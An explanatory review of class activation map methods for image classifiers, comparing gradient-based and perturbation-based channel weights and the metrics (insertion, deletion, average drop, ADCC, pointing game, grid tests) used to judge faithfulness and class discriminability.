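# Combining gradient-based and perturbation-based weights in saliency maps

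## Heat maps built from weighted channels, and the two properties asked of them

A saliency map is laid over an image to show which parts of it mattered to a model's output. For image classifiers, one of the most common kinds is the class activation map (CAM), a heat map for a single class. It is a weighted sum of grids of numbers inside the network, with one weight per grid. The technique dates from 2015, and many later methods build on it. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that produce, refine or analyse such maps. Some methods take their weights from gradients, while others get them by altering the image or the network and measuring how the class score changes. A smaller group combines both kinds of weight, on the theory that each is good at something the other does badly.

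*FD-CAM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests VGG16, a widely used image classifier, on a picture of a dog and a cat. The network scored the dog at 97.12% and the cat at 0.68%. A heat map of this kind for "cat" is supposed to explain the network's score, which might come from the cat's face, from fur that both animals share, or from a sofa that often appears in training photographs of cats. A map that marks whatever produced the 0.68% could therefore differ from the obvious one, which marks the cat.

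### From pixels to a class score

A classifier such as VGG16 is a convolutional network, whose basic part is the convolutional layer. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, learned in training, across a grid of numbers, which for the first layer is the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its own numbers and adds up the results, so every filter produces a new two-dimensional grid. This grid is called a channel, activation map or feature map, and A^k stands for the k-th one. A high value in a channel means that the filter's pattern is present at that position. Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping*, write that early layers usually respond to colours and edges, and deeper layers to larger patterns.

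Pooling layers between the convolutional layers shrink the grids. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, each channel in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 measures 14 by 14 cells, so one cell corresponds to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels (own calculation).

The remaining layers turn the channels into one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits into class probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of those values over all classes. Every class appears in that sum, so the probability of "cat" can fall merely because the logit of "dog" went up. Softmax also magnifies differences. A gap of only about 5 between the dog and cat logits makes the dog's probability about 143 times the cat's (own calculation). Standard VGG16 chooses among 1,000 classes, and the other 998 share the remaining 2.2%, so the cat's 0.68% is still roughly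 300 times their average (own calculation). Something in the picture supports "cat", but the probability alone doesn't show whether it is the cat itself.

Researchers can calculate a channel's weight from gradients or perturbations. A gradient is the rate at which a class score would rise if one number in the network increased by a tiny amount. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every cell of every channel. A perturbation is a larger change, such as blacking out part of the image or setting a channel to zero. The researcher then runs the network again and compares the new score with the old one. Perturbations take more computation because each one requires a new run, but they measure the effect of a change that was actually made, while gradients describe how the score behaves very close to the current image.

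### The common formula

Nearly all the methods fit one formula. For class c,

L^c = ReLU( Σ_k w_k^c A^k )

Here w_k^c is the weight of channel k for class c, and the sum is taken at each cell over all channels of the chosen layer. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) use it in *Grad-CAM*, the best-known method with gradient weights, because they are interested in features with a positive influence on the class. They argue that cells with negative totals probably belong to other classes, and they report that without ReLU their maps sometimes marked more than the class in question.

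The result is still a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Upsampling stretches it to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each pixel with a blend of the nearest cells. The heat map's smooth contours therefore come from the interpolation and carry no extra evidence about the network. Stretching a cell over the patch of image beneath it also makes sense only if that patch alone determined the cell's value. *FAME* (2026), which proposes a method that follows gradients back to the pixels, reports that in deeper networks each cell depends on a much larger area than CAM methods assume.

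An invented example shows how much a heat map depends on the weights. A layer has three channels, which respond to fur, a dog's snout and a cat's whiskers. The example uses only two cells, one on the dog and one on the cat. The table gives the channel values and two candidate sets of weights for "cat" (own calculation).

| Channel | Value at the dog | Value at the cat | Weights, set A | Weights, set B |
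|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Snout | 5 | 0 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Whiskers | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Weighted sum at the dog | | | −3 | 2.5 |
| Weighted sum at the cat | | | 8 | 2.3 |

With set A, the dog's cell drops to zero after ReLU and only the cat is highlighted. With set B, both animals are highlighted, the dog slightly more. The channels are the same in both cases, and would be the same for "dog" or "airliner", because the network computes them before any class score. Once the layer is fixed, the class affects the map only through the weights, which is why so much of the literature consists of new ways to choose w_k^c. Eshghi and colleagues name the choice of layer and the manner of evaluation as the other main differences between papers.

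### The original method

The first version did not have to estimate the weights at all. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks in which very little happens after the last convolutional layer. Such a network adds up each channel over all its cells, a step called global average pooling (the average differs from the sum only by a constant factor). It then computes the logit of class c as a weighted sum of these totals, with weights w_k^c that it learned in training:

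logit of c = Σ_k w_k^c Σ_(i,j) A^k_(i,j) = Σ_(i,j) Σ_k w_k^c A^k_(i,j)

where i and j number the rows and columns of the grid. The second form only swaps the order of the two sums, and the inner sum on the right is the class activation map. Zhou and colleagues applied no ReLU, and they set the constant term of the last layer to zero, so the cells of their map add up exactly to the logit. Few later methods can offer such a clean account of where a score came from.

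The maps also differed by class within one image. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part, while the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part.

The method requires a particular architecture. VGG networks and AlexNet, an older classifier, end in several fully connected layers, in which every input feeds into every output, so no single weight links a channel to a class. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a new convolutional layer and global average pooling, then trained the networks further on 1.3 million images. The share of images for which the top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for the VGG network and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though adding two more convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%. People who want to explain a particular network also have to replace it with a modified one, which is perhaps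 a bigger problem than the lost accuracy. Later methods leave the network unchanged and get their weights from gradients and score changes instead.

### Faithfulness and class discriminability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map shows what the model's score depends on. Class discriminability is the degree to which maps for different classes in one image mark the evidence for each class separately. In the table above, set A is better for class discriminability, but the table doesn't show which set is more faithful. If the network's score for "cat" in this picture depends mostly on fur, set B gives the more faithful map, and the highlighting on the dog is correct.

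It is easy to construct a map with class discriminability but no faithfulness. A program that traces the outlines of animals could highlight the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog" without ever running the classifier. The two maps would separate the classes perfectly but contain no information about VGG16. Real methods are less extreme, but they can also highlight regions the classifier did not use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network similar to VGG under a constraint that kept it from using the lower part of the image. Most of the CAM methods they examined can still give positive scores to that part.

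The reverse case arises when a network uses the same evidence for two classes. If the "dog" and "cat" logits both depend mainly on fur, faithful maps for the two classes will look alike and won't show what separates them. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) encountered a mild form of this problem in *CASE*. Their method removes whatever the target class shares with the classes the network most often confuses with it. They note that the remaining distinctive features may influence the model's confidence less than shared, strongly active regions do.

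The picture of the dog and the cat also raises the question of which score the map should be faithful to. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a picture of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until VGG16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probabilities of the two animals fell to around 10^−20 and 10^−16. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals, which Selvaraju and colleagues count as robustness. This certainly shows class discriminability, but whether it shows faithfulness depends on the score. Grad-CAM explains the logit, which may still respond to the cat's pixels, whereas the class probability is already so close to zero that covering the cat can barely lower it.

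A map can also highlight the right object without being faithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a paper on explanations in vision-language tasks, adopts a definition that separates the model's actual decision process from the correct grounds for an answer. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues make the same point about tests that compare heat maps with the outlines of objects. If the network bases its decision on the background, a map that explains it well will score poorly on such a test.

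### A different trade-off with a similar name

In the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a trade-off between faithfulness and interpretability, meaning how easily a human can understand the explanation. It is easy to confuse with the trade-off between faithfulness and class discriminability. They argue that a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, which no one could read for a deep network, so any explanation a person can grasp at a glance must leave something out. This trade-off exists even for a network with a single class, whereas class discriminability concerns how the maps for two classes relate to each other and can be checked by a computer without human judgment.

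The Grad-CAM paper presents its maps as strong on both faithfulness and class discriminability compared with the methods of 2016, and reports no conflict between the two. Score-CAM, the best-known method with score-change weights, did not appear until 2019, so that comparison could not have revealed the conflict Li and colleagues describe.

A third notion, plausibility, is how convincing an explanation seems to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg separate it from faithfulness and give the example of a judge who relies on an explanation of a program's prediction about reoffending. They warn that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting. A sharp heat map centered on a cat is very plausible whether or not it is faithful, so arguments based on sample pictures call for care.

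### The claim

Li and colleagues claim that gradient weights give class discriminability and score-change weights give faithfulness, and that neither kind normally excels at both but a suitable blend can. They reason that the gradient of the photograph's "cat" score can be substantial even when the score itself is tiny, so gradient weights still pick out the cat. But averaging the gradient over a whole channel discards spatial detail and may lose some of the objects when there are several. Score-change weights measure how much a real alteration changes the output. With "cat" at 0.68%, though, the alteration may hardly move the score, which leaves little signal for setting the weights.

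Other papers support parts of this more cautiously. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) argues that local sensitivity differs from sufficient evidence, and that finding out what a model relies on requires perturbing something. Eshghi and colleagues write only that a method without gradients "may be more faithful but expensive".

The claim also changed as others took it up. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that the two families "fail in opposite ways", but it credits methods without gradients with broad coverage of the object, which is a different property from faithfulness. If a network recognises cats by their ears, a map that covers the whole cat is less faithful than one that marks only the ears.

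Other evidence also contradicts the first half of the claim. Williamson and colleagues compared the maps for the two most probable classes of each image, using four networks trained on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. A method passed on a network if the brightest 5% of pixels in the two maps typically overlapped by less than half. Grad-CAM passed on one network and Score-CAM on three, the opposite of what the claim predicts. The two most probable classes may well be closely related, such as two breeds of dog, which makes this a harder test than an image of a dog beside a cat. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that gradient weights are naturally class-discriminative.

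## How faithfulness and class discriminability are measured

For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which pixels a network's score depends on, so there is no correct heat map to compare with. Most tests of faithfulness therefore remove the pixels that a map marks, or keep only those pixels, and record how the class score changes. Tests of class discriminability usually compare the map with the known position of an object. The claims about gradient weights and score-change weights are based on these tests, but in some of them a map that contains no information about the network can rank first.

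### Insertion and deletion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced both tests in *RISE*. The paper's method, also called RISE, hides random parts of an image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the model gives the class for the masked image.

Deletion starts from the whole image. The tester records the class probability, sets the N pixels with the highest values in the heat map to zero, and runs the network again. The next N pixels follow, until the image is blank. If p_i is the probability after step i of n, the score is the area under the curve:

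deletion = (1/n) Σ_(i=1..n) (p_(i−1) + p_i) / 2

If the map is faithful, the probability should drop quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and one map lowers it to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 in four steps, while another lowers it to 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The area is about 0.23 for the first map and 0.49 for the second (own calculation).

Insertion reverses the deletion process by starting from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restoring the original pixels, the most salient first. A high area under the curve is better for insertion. Li and colleagues use the overall score, which is the insertion area minus the deletion area.

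Insertion uses a blurred image because sharp-edged patches can create spurious evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region on a plain grey canvas, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, since a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

These choices matter so much that insertion scores are comparable within a paper, but hardly between papers. Three papers report deletion and insertion scores for Grad-CAM on VGG16 with ImageNet validation images: Petsiuk and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*. The deletion scores are almost identical, at 0.109, 0.112 and 0.111, but the insertion scores are 0.615, 0.536 and 0.196. A different starting image may explain the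 gap, because Petsiuk and colleagues found that a blurred start raises the insertion score of every method. Some studies also stop early, after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023). *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean-coloured and blurred fills, which makes them less dependent on any one fill.

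*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also reports that insertion scores improve when a map is more spread out, and deletion scores when it is sharper. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that both scores depend heavily on the first few steps. Both papers prefer deletion because its early images are close to the original, while those in insertion are close to an artificial canvas. This preference is convenient, since RISE does very well at insertion in both papers and clearly beats the method proposed in *Look at the Variance!*.

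Subtracting one area from the other can hide such differences. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Group-CAM had the best deletion score, 0.092, but its overall score of 0.448 was slightly below that of Ablation-CAM, which switches off one channel at a time. Score-CAM scored 0.436 and Grad-CAM 0.424, which slightly favours score-change weights.

### Images unlike the training data

Networks learn from intact photographs. Blacking out a third of a photograph's pixels makes it unlike anything in the training set, and this alone may lower the class probability, even if the evidence for the class is still there. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

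One early remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), retrains the network on images with the marked pixels removed. This makes altered images part of the training data, but the network can then learn to identify the class from the shape of the gap, such as a cat-shaped hole. ROAR also requires retraining for every method tested.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) try to avoid both drawbacks in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune one copy of the network on images with randomly chosen pixels or patches missing, up to a fixed share of the image. Since the gaps are random, they carry no information about the class, and the same copy can be used to test every heat map. During the test, they remove a random selection of the marked pixels, keeping the share removed within the limit used in fine-tuning.

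To check whether this works, they took heat maps from an established method and added noise in steps from 0 to 100%. More noise should make a map worse, so the correct ranking is known. They then measured how well each test recovered that ranking when the most salient pixels were removed first. The table gives the rank correlations for Grad-CAM maps on two collections of small photographs, with a ResNet classifier. A value of −1 means a perfect ranking and +1 a reversed one.

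| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| R-Fidelity (random removal, no fine-tuning) | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, plain removal ranked the maps almost backwards, with the noisier ones ahead, and ROAR did even worse. F-Fidelity was the only test whose ranking was roughly correct. On Tiny ImageNet, it tied for first with the simpler R-Fidelity, so fine-tuning is not always necessary.

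When the testers kept the salient pixels and removed the others, all four tests recovered the ranking perfectly on both datasets. This result doesn't fit well with the preference for deletion. The removal test failed on CIFAR-100 even though its images stayed close to the originals, while a test that kept only the salient pixels worked without any correction.

F-Fidelity also has two limits. It tests a fine-tuned copy, which may have learned to rely on different evidence than the network the map is meant to explain does. And distinguishing a clean map from a noisy one is probably easier than distinguishing a Grad-CAM map from a Score-CAM map, which people usually want such a test to do.

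### Average drop and average increase

These tests need only one altered image per heat map. The tester multiplies each pixel by the map's value at that point, between 0 and 1, so unmarked regions turn black and weakly marked ones turn dim. For image m, let y_m be the class score for the full image and o_m the score for the masked one. With M images,

average drop = (100/M) Σ_m max(0, y_m − o_m) / y_m

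average increase = (100/M) Σ_m [o_m > y_m]

where the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A low average drop and a high average increase are better. Here is an example with three images (own calculation).

| Image | Full image, y | Masked image, o | Drop | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 25% | no |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0% | yes |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 80% | no |
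| Average | | | 35% | 33% |

The third image lost only 0.08 but contributes most to the average, because the formula divides each loss by the original score. A fall from 0.68% to 0.34% for the cat in Li and colleagues' picture would therefore count as much as a fall from 97.12% to 48.56% for the dog. The second image's gain does not offset the other images' losses, because the formula counts a gain as zero.

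Published versions of the formula sometimes differ. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) prints it with the masked score in the denominator, which would make the third image's drop 400%. This is probably a slip, because the paper later uses the result in a combined score that only makes sense for drops of up to 100%.

A more serious flaw is that broad maps nearly always do well, because the class score tends to fall less when more of the image is left visible. This affects the comparison between the two kinds of weight. On ResNet-50, another standard classifier, Poppi and colleagues measured an average drop of 33.0% for Grad-CAM and 8.6% for Score-CAM. But the Score-CAM maps also had a mean value of about 0.42, against 0.22 for Grad-CAM, so they let through almost twice as much of the image. This may account for some of Score-CAM's advantage.

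### Fake-CAM and the combined scores

Poppi and colleagues built an extreme example of this flaw, a method they called Fake-CAM. Its map is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner, where it is 0. The masked image is therefore almost identical to the original, and the map is the same for every class and every network. They ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. These are the results for VGG16.

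| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42% | 5.92% |
| Score-CAM | 26.13% | 24.75% |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15% | 45.51% |

Poppi and colleagues tested six networks, and Fake-CAM had the lowest average drop on all of them. They write that it also had the highest average increase on all six, but their figures show Score-CAM ahead on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. Fake-CAM's average increase is high because the metric counts how many scores rise, regardless of how much. Blacking out one corner of the image changes the score very slightly, and such a small change should raise the score about as often as it lowers it.

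On VGG16, Fake-CAM even beat Grad-CAM at insertion, by 0.357 to 0.196, but it did worse at deletion, where lower is better, with 0.329 against 0.111. The overall scores, insertion minus deletion, are 0.028 for Fake-CAM and 0.084 for Grad-CAM (own calculation). This is a good argument for reporting the difference between the two areas, even though it hides some information.

To penalise such maps, Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined metric, ADCC. It has three ingredients:

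- average drop (AD), as a fraction between 0 and 1;
- coherency (Coh), the correlation between the original map and a new map that the same method makes from the masked image, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1;
- complexity (Com), the mean value of the map, which is low when the map marks little.

ADCC is their harmonic mean, with complexity and average drop turned round so that higher is better:

ADCC = 3 / ( 1/Coh + 1/(1 − Com) + 1/(1 − AD) )

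ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low whenever one of its components is very low. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, which makes 1/(1 − complexity) very large and reduces its ADCC to 0.01%. On VGG16, Grad-CAM scored 53.5% and Score-CAM 81.7%. On both ResNeXt networks, however, Grad-CAM had the highest ADCC, so the better kind of weight depended on the network even when the metric and images were the same.

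ADCC only partly measures faithfulness. Its complexity term depends on the map alone, and its coherency term measures how stable a method is when applied to its own output. Fake-CAM has a coherency of 100%.

ADCC can also be fooled. Domeniconi and colleagues built a map called HalfCAM, with the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Masking a picture with it only halves the brightness. If this did not lower the network's confidence at all, HalfCAM would have a coherency of 1, a complexity of 0.5 and a drop of 0, giving an ADCC of 75% (own calculation), well above Grad-CAM's result on VGG16. In tests with 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC values were comparable with those of real methods.

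Researchers have repeated the warning about Fake-CAM more than they have acted on it. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) repeats it, then relies mainly on ADCC, average increase and average drop in deletion. The last of these masks the image with the inverted map, and a larger fall in the score counts as a better result. Fake-CAM should do very well on this metric too, because its inverted map leaves the image almost black.

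Domeniconi and colleagues replace average drop in the ADCC formula with an older test, ROAD (Remove And Debias), and call the resulting metric ARCC. ROAD removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once with the most salient first and once with the least salient first, and averages the differences in confidence. It fills the gaps with a noisy blend of the neighbouring pixels to make them less conspicuous. ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels, so a map's score stayed at 0.71 when they raised all its values to the power of 1/8, which makes the map look much broader. ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63 for the same change.

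They also tested the metrics on images where the correct region was known. They pasted geometric shapes onto busy drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books and used the same backgrounds for every class, so only the shape identified the class. They then produced maps for four networks with ten explanation methods. ARCC scores agreed best with the true outlines, and average drop scores agreed worst. On FunnyBirds, a second artificial dataset, ARCC and ROAD were about equal and average drop again came last.

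This is probably the most direct evidence against average drop, but it has limits. A network might recognise a triangle from one corner, in which case the full outline is not the correct map either. The CAM methods also ran on an early layer of each network, while most papers use the last convolutional layer.

### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) designed the pointing game, in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, to measure how well maps discriminate between classes. The tester finds the highest point of the map for a class. If it lies inside the box that a human annotator drew around an object of that class, it is a hit. The accuracy for each class is

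accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

and the final score is the average over all classes.

The natural baseline is to guess the centre of the image, which requires no network. Its success rate depends on the size of the boxes. A box more than half as wide and more than half as tall as the image always contains the centre. If a box spans 40% of the image's width and height and is placed at random, the guess succeeds 44% of the time (own calculation). Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle, which raises the success rate. A pointing score therefore means little without the score of the centre guess on the same images.

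The annotated boxes have the same weakness as object outlines when the network relies on the background. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a network recognises a car by the road beneath it. A map that correctly peaks on the road counts as a miss, while one that peaks on the car counts as a hit.

The game is also an imperfect test of class discriminability. A program that ignores the class and finds the most prominent object gets a hit every time if the picture contains only one object. Only pictures with several classes can distinguish such a program from one that responds to the class, and Li and colleagues chose the VOC2007 collection because it has more of them. Since only the highest point counts, a map for "cat" can cover the dog completely and still score a hit if its peak is on the cat.

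### Grids of photographs

It is possible to make pictures with several classes on purpose. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, use grids of two by two photographs, each from a different class. They accept only photographs that the network on its own classifies with a confidence of at least 0.99. For the class of photograph i, the score is the share of the map's positive values that falls on that photograph:

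L_i = (sum of positive values in photograph i) / (sum of positive values in the whole grid)

The grid pointing game scores the whole saliency map over a grid of four photographs. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one 0.25, so Fake-CAM's nearly uniform map would gain nothing. Guessing the centre doesn't help either, because all four photographs meet there.

The grid pointing game measures class discriminability better than it measures faithfulness. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, the second dog may raise the score of the first breed, and a faithful map should then mark both. Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version, DiFull. The network processes each photograph separately and gives each its own output, which the other three photographs cannot influence, so a map for one output is wrong wherever it marks another photograph. To make the test harder, they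 put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. A map that marks everything typical of the class will mark both, although only one of them affected the score.

In an extended version, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, tested more networks, including VGG19 and ResNet-152. The results do not divide neatly between gradients and perturbations:

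- Most methods that follow gradients back to the pixels did poorly in the ordinary grid, where their marks fell almost as often outside the right photograph as inside. In DiFull they were nearly perfect, because a photograph without influence has a gradient of zero.
- Grad-CAM, with gradient weights, and Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, with score-change weights, all did worse in DiFull than in the ordinary grid when applied to the last layer. They marked both photographs of the repeated class.
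- Occlusion, which covers one small patch of the image at a time, did well in DiFull. RISE did poorly in every version, because its random masks give credit to pixels that merely share a mask with important ones.

The second result matters most for the dispute over weights. A CAM method of this type gives each channel a single weight, and a channel that responds to cats is active wherever there is a cat, so no choice of weight can separate a cat that affected the model's score from one that did not. If both cats activate the channels equally, the method's score on this test cannot exceed 0.5 (own calculation). Layer-CAM, which uses gradients but gives each cell its own weight, avoided the error. At least in this test, whether weights were assigned per channel or per cell mattered more than whether they came from gradients or score changes.

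Rao and colleagues also found that much of the apparent difference between methods comes from the layer each one explains. Two pixel-gradient methods that performed badly on the input image did nearly as well as Grad-CAM when they too explained only the last layer.

A grid is also an unusual input for a network trained on single photographs. But each photograph in it stays intact, so the problem is probably milder than with blacked-out pixels.

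### Do the tests agree?

Faithfulness metrics often disagree about which method is best. In Poppi and colleagues' results for ResNeXt-101, Score-CAM had the best average drop of the real methods, a smoothed version of Grad-CAM++ had the best insertion score, and plain Grad-CAM had the best ADCC. Reporting only one of these metrics could therefore have made any of the three look best.

Later work finds the same on a larger scale. A 2025 review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, concludes that rankings by ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually disagree. *DocXEval* (2026) calculated rank correlations between faithfulness metrics for models that read documents. One metric correlated moderately with several others, at around 0.5 to 0.65, while two did not correlate with any of the rest. These figures may not apply to photograph classifiers, which are very different models. *Local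 Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they conflict.

Some of the disagreement comes from noise and strange images, but better measurement would not remove all of it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that some common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of these criteria, sufficiency, measures how much of the score remains when only the marked features are kept, which is also the idea behind average drop. Another, comprehensiveness, measures how far the score falls when the marked features are removed, as deletion does.

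Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two maps differently. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 if it sees both ears or all the whiskers, and 0.1 otherwise. One map marks both ears, and a second marks one ear and half the whiskers. The first map is better by sufficiency, because keeping only what it marks leaves the probability at 0.9, while keeping only what the second marks lowers it to 0.1. The second map is better by comprehensiveness, because removing what it marks lowers the probability to 0.1, while removing both ears leaves it at 0.9 since the whiskers are still there (own calculation).

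Neither result is a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" does not specify which comparison to use, and that anyone choosing a test must justify it by the explanation's purpose. Someone who wants to know whether the model would still classify a crop of the picture as a cat needs the first comparison, while finding out what to cover up so that the model no longer sees a cat requires the second.

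## Weights from gradients

Most methods with gradient weights are variations on Grad-CAM that change only one step of its calculation.

### The Grad-CAM weight

Let y^c be the logit of class c. For each cell of channel k, Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the logit, which is the derivative ∂y^c/∂A^k_(i,j). In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, this gives 14 × 14 = 196 derivatives per channel, and Grad-CAM averages them:

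w_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_(i,j) ∂y^c/∂A^k_(i,j)

where Z is the number of cells. If every cell of the channel rose by a tiny amount ε, the logit would rise by about Z·ε·w_k^c (own calculation).

In the networks that Zhou and colleagues used, the logit is a weighted sum of channel averages, so every derivative in channel k equals the learned weight divided by Z. Their average is therefore the same number, and Grad-CAM reproduces the original class activation map up to a constant factor, which disappears when the map is rescaled for display. In VGG16, fully connected layers follow the channels, so the derivatives differ from cell to cell and averaging them is a simplification.

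Selvaraju and colleagues also tested other choices by drawing a box around the largest bright region of each map and comparing it with the annotated box on ImageNet images. The box was wrong for 59.65% of images with the average derivative and 59.96% with the largest derivative, so choosing one over the other hardly matters for finding the object. Leaving out the ReLU raised the error to 74.98%. Taking the absolute value of every derivative lowered the error slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%, even though this treats evidence against the class as evidence for it. They point out that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so the test can't detect a loss of class discriminability.

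### Why the weights differ between classes

In the last fully connected layer, each class has its own row of learned weights. The backward pass for "cat" starts from the cat's row and the pass for "dog" from the dog's row, and both then run through the same layers. Training fixes these rows, so they don't shrink when a class gets a low score. The cat in Li and colleagues' picture, which scores 0.68%, can therefore have gradients as large as the dog's.

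Differentiating the class probability would give a different result. If p_c is the probability of class c,

∂p_c/∂A = p_c ( ∂y^c/∂A − Σ_j p_j ∂y^j/∂A )

where j runs over all classes. The factor p_c is tiny for the cat, but it is the same for every channel, so rescaling the map would undo it. The subtraction inside the bracket does change the map. Since the dog has 97% of the probability, the cat's weights would be roughly the cat's gradients minus the dog's (own calculation). Grad-CAM uses the logit and involves neither the factor nor the subtraction.

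Grad-CAM can also produce a map for a class that is absent from the picture, because every class has gradients. Rescaling then makes a faint map look as bright as a strong one. In a variant of the pointing game, Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for a network's five most probable classes and rejected a class if the highest value of its map fell below a threshold. A correct rejection counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for c-MWP, the contrastive method of Zhang, Lin and colleagues. The map's highest value before rescaling seems to carry some information about whether the class is present, and the usual coloured overlay hides that information.

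### Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) criticise averaging the gradients because it favours large objects. They imagine three channels of 80 cells each, in which a pattern fills 15, 4 and 2 cells. The gradient is 1 where the pattern is present and 0 elsewhere. The Grad-CAM weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest object is 7.5 times fainter than the largest, although each of its cells matters just as much. The same can happen with several dogs in one picture if they activate different channels.

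Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

w_k^c = Σ_(i,j) α_(i,j) ReLU( ∂Y^c/∂A^k_(i,j) )

To find the factors α, Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the score Y^c is a weighted sum of channel totals, as in Zhou and colleagues' networks. They insert the formula for the weights, differentiate twice more with respect to one cell, and solve for α:

α_(i,j) = D₂ / (2 D₂ + S_k D₃)

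Here D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of the score with respect to the cell, and S_k is the sum of the channel's values. The logit of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the score has to be a curved function of the logit. Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive exact expressions for several such functions, including the exponential, for which α becomes 1/(2 + g·S_k), where g is the gradient of the logit at that cell. If the cells in the example have a value of 1 where the pattern is present, the three weights are proportional to 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50 (own calculation). The smallest object is still fainter than the largest, but by a factor of 1.8 instead of 7.5.

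The drawback of discarding negative gradients is that no channel can count against a class. In the invented example with fur, snout and whiskers, set A removed the dog from the cat's map only because the snout had a weight of −1. With that weight at 0, the dog's cell has a value of 2 and the cat's has 8, so the dog reappears at a quarter of the cat's brightness (own calculation). Grad-CAM++ is probably better suited to finding every instance of one class than to separating two classes.

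Its formula may also be unstable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) argues mathematically that the ratio of higher derivatives, together with the ReLU steps, can make a map change abruptly after a small change to the image or the network. It doesn't establish how often this happens.

XGrad-CAM, which Fu, Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps the negative gradients and changes only how the gradients are averaged, so each channel still gets a single weight. As Taimeskhanov and colleagues define it, XGrad-CAM multiplies each cell's gradient by the cell's share of the channel's total activation before averaging. A gradient therefore has no effect on the weight if the channel's activation in that cell is zero. Fu and colleagues chose this formula to satisfy the axioms of sensitivity and conservation.

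### The test with human raters

The Grad-CAM paper directly tests class discriminability. Selvaraju and colleagues took PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs that contained exactly two annotated categories and made a separate visualisation for each category. They showed these to 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked which of the two categories was depicted. The test covered 90 image-category pairs and four methods, for a total of 360 visualisations. Each visualisation received nine ratings, or 3,240 ratings in all (own calculation).

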